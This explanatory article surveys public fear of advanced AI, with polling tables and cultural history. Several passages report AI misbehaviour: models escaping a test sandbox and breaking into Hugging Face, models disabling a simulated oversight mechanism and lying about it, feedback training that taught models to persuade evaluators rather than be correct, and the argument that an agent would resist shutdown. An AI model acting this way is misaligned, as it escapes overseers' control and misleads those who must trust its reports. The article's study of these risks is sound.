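# Public fears about advanced AI: loss of control, dehumanisation and existential risk

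## What are people afraid of when they fear advanced AI?

Public fear of advanced AI is the worry that artificial intelligence will do serious harm as it grows more capable. Most people who share this worry neither build nor study the technology. Some fear that AI systems will act beyond human control. Others fear that machines will replace doctors, teachers and friends, and that human care will disappear as a result. Others fear that AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless.

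Fears about advanced AI mostly concern general-purpose systems, which handle many kinds of task in many settings, whereas older software did one narrow job. By late 2026, AI agents, programs that plan and take actions by themselves, can use websites, write and run code, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a government summit, reported that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks of about half an hour. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, after working on it with the company's Claude model. Within about a week, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "superintelligence is arriving"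 and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Models also pass medical exams, though Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

### Three fears, three examples

The fear of losing control of AI gained a real example in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack when the models, with no person directing them, escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* (Henrys) reports that OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI later called it a "warning shot", but stressed that the test conditions, with reduced safeguards,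 did not resemble its normal products, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

People can fear everyday harms from AI, such as the loss of human contact, without expecting machines to escape human control. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, says that overuse of AI "can create a lack of personal connections" and can make people lazy because they no longer look things up for themselves. She adds that the speed of AI development does not really bother her.

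The fear of extinction reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. In a viral post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about this outcome, explained the fear in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) by saying that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans, "and we don't know how to do that safely".

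People can have several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his first concern was losing his job, and then brought up the film *Terminator*.

### What "superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets much the same threshold. It is a petition to prohibit developing such systems until scientists agree that doing so is safe and the public supports it.

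American usage became confusing in the autumn of 2026. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A spam filter would fit this definition. California's governor ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". When a pollster asks about "super intelligence", an American might now think of either a machine that outsmarts humanity or the chatbot on their phone.

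### How a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Developers train modern models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not intend. Sometimes the training target poorly reflects what people want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Sometimes the system learns the wrong behaviour from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

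The argument that such mistakes could lead to catastrophe draws on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Almost any level of ability can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not want anything that people would approve of. The second, known as instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win any games once it is turned off, so any plan that keeps it running and winning some games scores higher than shutdown. Unless something else in its goal counts against that plan, the robot has a reason to resist being turned off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.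 It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goal, because a robot with a different goal would win less chess. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence with whatever goal a flawed training process happened to give it. People will want to correct the goal, the system will have a reason to stop them, and it will be better than they are at almost every skill needed to do so.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, while adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to object. The usual objection is that people can always pull the plug. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) replies that a robot able to foresee being unplugged would make preventing it a subgoal.

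That reply seems right, but a system needs much more than a reason to resist in order to succeed. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions that must all hold: the system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and work somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Evidence on the tendency is mixed. In a laboratory test, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but an instruction like that strongly encourages such behaviour. On ability, the review judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out long autonomous operations, though the Hugging Face break-in five months later makes that judgement look dated.

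Philosophers also dispute how much instrumental convergence can prove. Bostrom later concluded from it that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building superintelligence, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to test whether the thesis supports that conclusion. Among people who work on AI, much of the disagreement is about the more basic question of whether future systems will have goals of their own at all. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of opinion among 111 respondents. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that can be switched off when it misbehaves, a view on which nobody will build a machine like the chess robot. People in the other see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive for self-preservation.

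### Loss of control and existential risk

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act in the world. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face incident does not meet that definition. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and tightened its restrictions in response. The incident is better evidence that models can get past particular safeguards than that people can no longer stop them.

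People could also lose control without a struggle. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. In an interview covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, OpenAI head Sam Altman allowed for both when he spoke of humanity "intentionally or accidentally" ceding the future to far more capable systems.

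Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or is permanently and severely disempowered. It overlaps with loss of control, but either can happen without the other. People might lose control of AI systems that run a power grid, suffer terribly for a year, and recover. A group that used AI to design a pathogen could in principle cause an existential catastrophe even though the AI followed its instructions exactly. Because the definition includes permanent disempowerment, it also covers a future in which everyone is alive and comfortable but human decisions no longer matter. Most respondents probably don't consider that possibility when they answer a poll question about "the end of humanity".

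### Harm by AI systems and harm by people using them

The pathogen example raises the question of who intends the harm. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam messages, a person intends the harm and AI is the tool. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given its models a difficult cybersecurity problem, but nobody had asked them to attack another company to solve it. Bengio and colleagues therefore separate malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control. They put systemic risks, such as job losses, in a third category. These can arise even when every system works and every user means well.

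Some cases involve both human misuse and loss of control. A person could instruct an AI system to escape human control. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it acts against its user.

Much of the public argument is about which danger deserves more attention. TechRadar reports that Altman also fears one person, company or country becoming far too powerful through AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". His worry and Scher's support conflicting policies. People who fear concentrated power have reason to want many developers, which would alarm people who, like Scher, fear that nobody can build superintelligence safely. People with either fear might give a pollster the same answer, that they are very concerned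 about AI.

### Two senses of dehumanisation

People who say that AI dehumanises may mean that it treats someone as a case or an object rather than a full person. They may also mean that people lose abilities and relationships when a machine takes over a human role. The psychologist Nick Haslam's 2006 review, *Dehumanization*, gives an account that fits the first meaning closely but the second only partly.

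Haslam argues that people understand humanness, which dehumanisation denies, in two ways. The first covers traits that separate humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement and moral sense. The second covers traits that seem central to human nature whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotion and individual will. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of the first kind and curiosity as an example of the second. When Haslam and his colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on both kinds of humanness, traits rated high on one did not tend to be rated high on the other, and sometimes tended to be rated low.

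Haslam describes two forms of dehumanisation. In one, people deny others the traits that separate humans from animals and see them as beasts. This is typical of ethnic hatred and comes with disgust. In the other, which Haslam calls mechanistic, people see others as things or robots, without warmth, feeling or will. This form comes with indifference and doesn't require hostility.

People who fear AI in medicine largely fear mechanistic dehumanisation, in which a patient is treated like anyone else with the same scans and test results, whatever she says about her illness. Haslam collected complaints about hospitals staffed by human doctors that included the lack of touch and personal care, the reliance on technology and the neglect of the patient's individuality, so AI may aggravate a problem that already existed. His account does not fit AI exactly, because it describes how people perceive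 one another, and an AI system may not perceive the patient in that sense. It still applies to the patient's experience of being handled as an object.

The complaint about loss concerns what happens to people themselves. A pupil who is given every answer may never learn to find one, even if nobody regards the pupil as an object. Haslam's review touches on this worry in citing critics of computers in education, who feared less social contact and more standardised teaching. We need research on learning and social life to find out whether abilities and relationships actually decline, because a theory of how people see each other cannot settle that question.

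### Fear, concern and probability

Fear is a feeling, concern is a judgement that something deserves worry, and a probability estimate is a number for how likely something is to happen. The three can differ widely. In a survey covered by Tangermann (2026) in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, fear of AI outranked both fear of a loved one falling seriously ill and fear of "people I love dying". Nearly everyone will lose someone they love, so the respondents cannot have been ranking events by likelihood.

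Pollsters mostly measure concern, which is how worried people are about an outcome, rather than how likely they think it is. Someone may be deeply worried about human extinction while giving it only a 2% chance, because the stakes are so high, or be certain that AI will write most advertising and not care. Some poll questions measure neither concern nor likelihood. In November 2026, pollsters in Russia asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated, and about six in ten chose "justified", according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. A respondent could call the fear justified while feeling little of it and thinking the outcome improbable. Concern also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about when nobody has prompted them. Many people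 who tick "very concerned" may never bring the subject up themselves.

Each of these polls sampled the adults of one country, and countries differ. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, Americans under 30 expressed more concern about AI than those aged 60 or over, whereas in the Russian poll older people were the most likely to call the fears justified. The polls asked different questions, but the contrast is a reason not to treat American results as world opinion.

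The term "expert" is even looser. Surveys usually count someone as an AI expert because of a publication or a job. Some studies also consult superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy who may know little about AI. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people who had either a year of postgraduate work in machine learning or one accepted paper. About a tenth replied, two thirds of them academics. Most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the argument about the chess robot, as 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could equally arise because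 people who are already worried read about the subject.

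## How common are these fears, and what do the poll answers mean?

About half of American adults say they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In polls since 2023, the share expressing concern about AI ending humanity has ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on the date and the wording. About a quarter of voters say human extinction by AI is likely, but hardly any name AI among the issues that matter most to them. Much of the variation in these results arises because the questions measure different things.

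### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked nearly the same question since November 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. For the latest round, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

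| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| Dec 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| Aug 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| Jun 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| Jun 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

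Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the national figure has hardly moved since. The 2021 question was slightly different because it began by describing AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). This difference can't explain the rise, because the December 2022 round already used the newer wording and its result was almost the same as in 2021.

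The overall share of adults who are mainly concerned has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. It rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell every year among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%.

People can have quite different reasons for choosing "more concerned" in answer to Pew's question, which does not mention human survival. In the same June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The middle option also includes some worried people, because someone who is equally terrified and thrilled belongs to the 37% who feel both. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose as many feelings about AI as they liked. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47% and "skeptical" with 38%.

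### Concern about the end of humanity

In early April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. That total was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Fear of extinction therefore showed no lasting rise over those two years. The increase between March and June 2025 is uncertain, because the June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin on the difference between two polls of that size is nearly 6.

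Several polls in 2026 asked about similar outcomes in different words. The Argument, an American magazine, polled registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and published the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The research firm Public First polled six countries for Politico on 13–15 September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the American results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of that month, asked about a potential threat to human survival.

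| Date | Source and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | How concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| Jun 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 US adult citizens | The same | 43% very or somewhat |
| May–Jun 2026 | Jain, 3,008 US registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Sep 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune, 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
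| Sep 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | How concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

The last column does not show a trend, because the polls worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to be concerned about than AI actually ending the human race. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported an older poll with similarly permissive wording, in which 61% believed AI "could threaten civilization". Business Insider described the same result as a belief that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", which is a considerably stronger claim.

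The answer options in the Politico question create a different difficulty. The Russian news agency Interfax lists the full American results: 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk, 15% very low risk, 7% no risk and 15% unable to answer. The scale drops straight from "moderate" to "very low", so someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe has no obvious option. For most events 5% would be low, but a 5% chance that everyone dies hardly feels like a very low risk, so that person might well choose "moderate" or even "significant". The 63% who chose "moderate" or higher probably include many people who think humanity will survive.

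### Why a 5% risk can make someone "very concerned"

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people who told YouGov how "concerned" they were might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or some combination of these.

A person can put a risk at 5% and truthfully say they are "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad. A patient who hears that a lump has a 5% chance of being cancer will probably be very concerned, while agreeing that it is unlikely to be cancer. Extinction would be far worse. If we measure a danger by multiplying its probability by the number of deaths, a 5% chance of losing about 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

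Suppose someone is very concerned about any danger with an expected toll of at least one million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so she will be very concerned about it once its probability reaches 1 in 8,000. If she takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, she won't call extinction likely until its probability passes 50%. Between those two probabilities, she will honestly answer that she is "very concerned" about extinction and that it is "not likely". Few people work this out when a pollster asks, but the two answers are consistent whether or not they do.

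People can also think an outcome is likely without being concerned about it. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of those polled, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some religious respondents may not regard that ending as a disaster, and others may see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

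For AI, the two figures in that poll were almost the same, with 46% at least somewhat concerned and 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely. So asking about likelihood does not necessarily give a lower number. The answers depend heavily on what people take "somewhat likely" to mean and on whether the question has a deadline. YouGov's question had none, and someone thinking of the next ten thousand years could reasonably call many disasters somewhat likely.

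Rethink Priorities added time limits to the question in its own poll that month. It recruited 2,444 adults through an online research pool and adjusted the results to represent the American population. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. Different samples and answer scales may explain part of the difference from YouGov's 44%, but they can't explain the gap between 9% and 22%, because the same people gave both answers on the same scale.

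### Two YouGov polls and the effect of wording

YouGov ran its second poll because people had criticised the first as leading. In the first, respondents answered two other questions about AI before the one on extinction. One asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The other asked about a pause in some AI development and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made respondents more inclined to say they were concerned.

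For the second poll, on 7–11 April, YouGov questioned 1,000 adult citizens and changed the order of the questions. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after those on extinction. It began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, over periods from ten years to a million, and then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents first said how likely AI was to end the human race. YouGov then asked how concerned they were, leaving out the 10% who had answered "impossible".

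The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. This is good evidence that the earlier questions had not produced the worry. Question order could still have an effect, though, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, dropping the open letter's warning could have lowered concern, while a series of questions about extinction could have raised it.

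Answers to the second poll were also inconsistent. Before the poll mentioned any particular cause, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone with the second worry should also have the first, so the general figure should have been at least 66%. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause probably makes the danger easier to picture. A quarter of respondents were even concerned about extinction through an alien invasion, which suggests that people readily call themselves "somewhat concerned" about a danger when a pollster names it.

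Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. This is weak evidence of whether fear of AI had changed since June 2025, when the figure for AI was 43%, because "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If people answered consistently, the broader question would produce at least as much concern as the one about AI, but the nuclear example shows that people often answer inconsistently.

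How a question describes AI may matter more than the order. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas a Monmouth University poll of 805 people a few months earlier had found 9%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could well make people think of hostile robots. But Rethink Priorities also offered more levels of good and harm to choose from, and it could not say for certain what caused the gap, so the description may account for only part of it.

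Rethink Priorities also worried that some answers were "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because the subject is new to them. This was probably a bigger problem in 2023, before AI was constantly in the news. But people may still make up an answer when they have thought for only a few seconds about whether the risk of human extinction is "significant" or "moderate".

### Few people rank AI among their top issues

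The Argument's poll contains the sharpest contrast between believing in a danger and giving it priority. In that poll, 27% of voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Only about 2% of voters did both, so most of those who listed AI must have had something else in mind, such as jobs.

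The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter with only two choices who can't pay the rent may leave out something she cares about a good deal. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues more carefully that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see an effect in their own lives, but that opinion can move fast once they do. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it will take a crisis to make AI a higher priority for voters. A simpler possibility is that many people who tick "likely" don't believe it firmly enough to act on it. The poll doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

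Other evidence suggests that most people didn't worry much about AI day to day, at least in 2023. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's effects on themselves and society, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find job loss easier to imagine than human extinction. Asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% of respondents chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked below the four other specific causes, including asteroids.

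Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. People were looking several years ahead and not necessarily thinking about their vote. Someone can see AI as a big problem for the coming years and still vote on the price of food, so the result doesn't contradict The Argument's much lower figure of 6%.

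### Harm by people and harm by autonomous AI

When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

This was a forced choice, so the 52% may also worry about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published less than two weeks earlier, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival but only a third put autonomous agents first, so many of those concerned about survival must have chosen another answer. Many of them probably picture a person with a powerful tool, which the first section called malicious use, rather than the danger that misalignment researchers study.

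### Differences by age, sex and party

Older people tend to be warier of AI in general, but younger people are more afraid that it will end humanity. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that summer, 42% of the youngest group and 61% of the oldest were mainly concerned. By June 2026, the two groups were within 4 points of each other on Pew's question.

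YouGov found age gaps on extinction of about the same size for AI, climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, but none for nuclear weapons or world war. Young adults were also more pessimistic about humanity's prospects in general. Among them, 30% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. Some of their fear of AI may therefore reflect a general expectation of disaster.

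Using AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them, though this may be because frequent users were younger. In August 2026, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

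Women are more negative about AI than men are in many countries. Social Europe reports that men were more positive in all nine countries in one survey. Rethink Priorities found the same in the United States, where women were also more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. So women's greater wariness probably doesn't come from a stronger belief in superintelligence.

Democrats appear to have replaced Republicans as the American party more worried about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten civilisation, against 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, against 60% of Trump's. These two polls asked different questions, but polls that repeat the same question show a shift in the same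 direction. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. Rutgers found that the share of Democrats confident in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. By October about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times.

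The party gap is still small compared with the fear both sides share. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, even though Trump had played down such fears.

### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI in daily life. Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025, and about half of Americans were more concerned than excited. Only Italy matched that figure, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. People could also say they felt both equally, so the low figure in South Korea doesn't mean that South Koreans are enthusiastic. Across the 25 countries as a whole, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found more concern than excitement.

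Gallup's results look much more favourable. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gallup and Pew polled different sets of countries about a year apart and asked about different things. A student who enjoys using a chatbot but worries about finding a job could give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a concerned one.

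Within the West, YouGov found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than Western Europeans. In Britain and Australia, 66% thought that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, the highest share in the survey. Yet in every country at least two thirds of workers said they weren't worried about their own current job. Much of the pessimism evidently concerns other people or a more distant future.

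Politico's poll shows a different pattern for the survival of humanity. Nearly two thirds of adults in the United States, Canada, Britain and France saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* puts the French figure at 62.3%, almost the same as the American one, and adds that only Germany and Spain were clearly lower. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax gives a range of 55% to 65% for the six countries, so a majority saw at least a moderate risk even in Germany and Spain.

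Americans did stand out at the top of the scale, with 17% thinking the destruction of humanity almost certain, compared with 12% in France and an average of 12% across the six countries. All six are wealthy Western countries, so the poll can't show whether people in India or South Korea, who are much less worried about AI in daily life, are also less afraid that it will end humanity.

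## Where do these fears come from?

People feared thinking machines before any AI system existed, so no film or chatbot can fully explain the fear. Its best-known images come from stories, and news coverage of AI became far more frequent and more alarmed in tone after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Psychological research on other hazards suggests that many people would be wary of AI even without these influences, because it is new, possibly catastrophic and outside their control. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it is hard to say how much each source contributes.

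### Stories about creations that turn on their makers

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) calls Talos, a bronze giant who throws boulders at invaders of Crete in a Greek epic of the third century BC, the first "killer robot". In later stories, creations turn against their makers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist brings a creature to life and abandons it in disgust, and it kills people he loves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rise up and wipe out almost all of humanity. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026) credits the play with the word "robot". In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war to exterminate people.

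Frankenstein's creature wants revenge and Čapek's robots rebel against their masters, whereas the chess robot in the first section resists shutdown without resenting anyone. Among these stories, the closest match to the chess robot is in the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*, in which the network attacks because its operators try to switch it off. Dihal, who studies stories about AI at Cambridge, argues that such plots arise from what people hope machines will do. A machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil those hopes, and those qualities would also let it refuse.

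Scientists gave similar warnings early on. In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Researchers now call this problem misalignment. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Scientists have also influenced the films. Good, for example, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which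 a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

Newspapers had raised the alarm even earlier, in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) describes articles warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Journalists predicted mass redundancies and even human extinction, and found an early version of Alan Turing's computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Turing himself wrote that people would feel "greatly humbled" by superior machines even if they could switch them off at strategic moments. The 2018 article interprets this as a joke mocking the alarmists, since he called the prospect "remote" in 1951.

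Fears of job loss, loss of control and human extinction all appeared in newspapers more than thirty years before *The Terminator*, so the film cannot be their origin. Older stories may have contributed, because *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* were already well known.

### Which stories about AI worry people?

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured how people in Britain respond to eight of the most common stories about AI. The stories, four hopes each paired with a fear, come from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a study of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. The online survey had 1,078 respondents, weighted to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI rated each story from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" and 8 to 10 as "excited".

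| "AI might…" | Intended as | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier by doing more tasks | Hope | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| transform medicine so that we could live forever | Hope | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | Hope | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | Hope | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
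| make us over-reliant and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | Fear | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| make us prefer AI to human interaction | Fear | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| let computers become more powerful than us | Fear | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | Fear | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only easier lives and longer lives raised more excitement than concern. The "perfect friend" was meant as a hope, but nearly three times as many people were concerned about it as excited. The two stories about losing human contact worried slightly more people than the one about computers becoming more powerful than us. However, Cave and colleagues admit that they blurred those two stories. They meant the one about over-reliance to be mainly about work, but its wording also mentioned relationships.

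Only 20% had heard the story about preferring AI to people, yet 51% were concerned about it, so many must have found it worrying when they first heard it. This counts against the idea that people fear only what they have seen repeatedly in films and newspapers. But people readily say they are concerned about a danger when a pollster names it, as the polls on alien invasion showed.

### Do films cause the fear?

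The AI researcher Timnit Gebru says in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that "pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". Many people learn about AI from fiction. In a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or TV shows (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*). Slightly more had learned about it from TV reports (42%) or social media (45%), and far fewer from using AI products (13%). One American wrote that "it ALWAYS ends badly" in science fiction.

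People who learn about AI from films don't necessarily learn to fear it, and few people mention films when they explain what AI is. When the British researchers asked respondents how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. This is only weak evidence that films don't matter, because people often forget where they picked up an idea.

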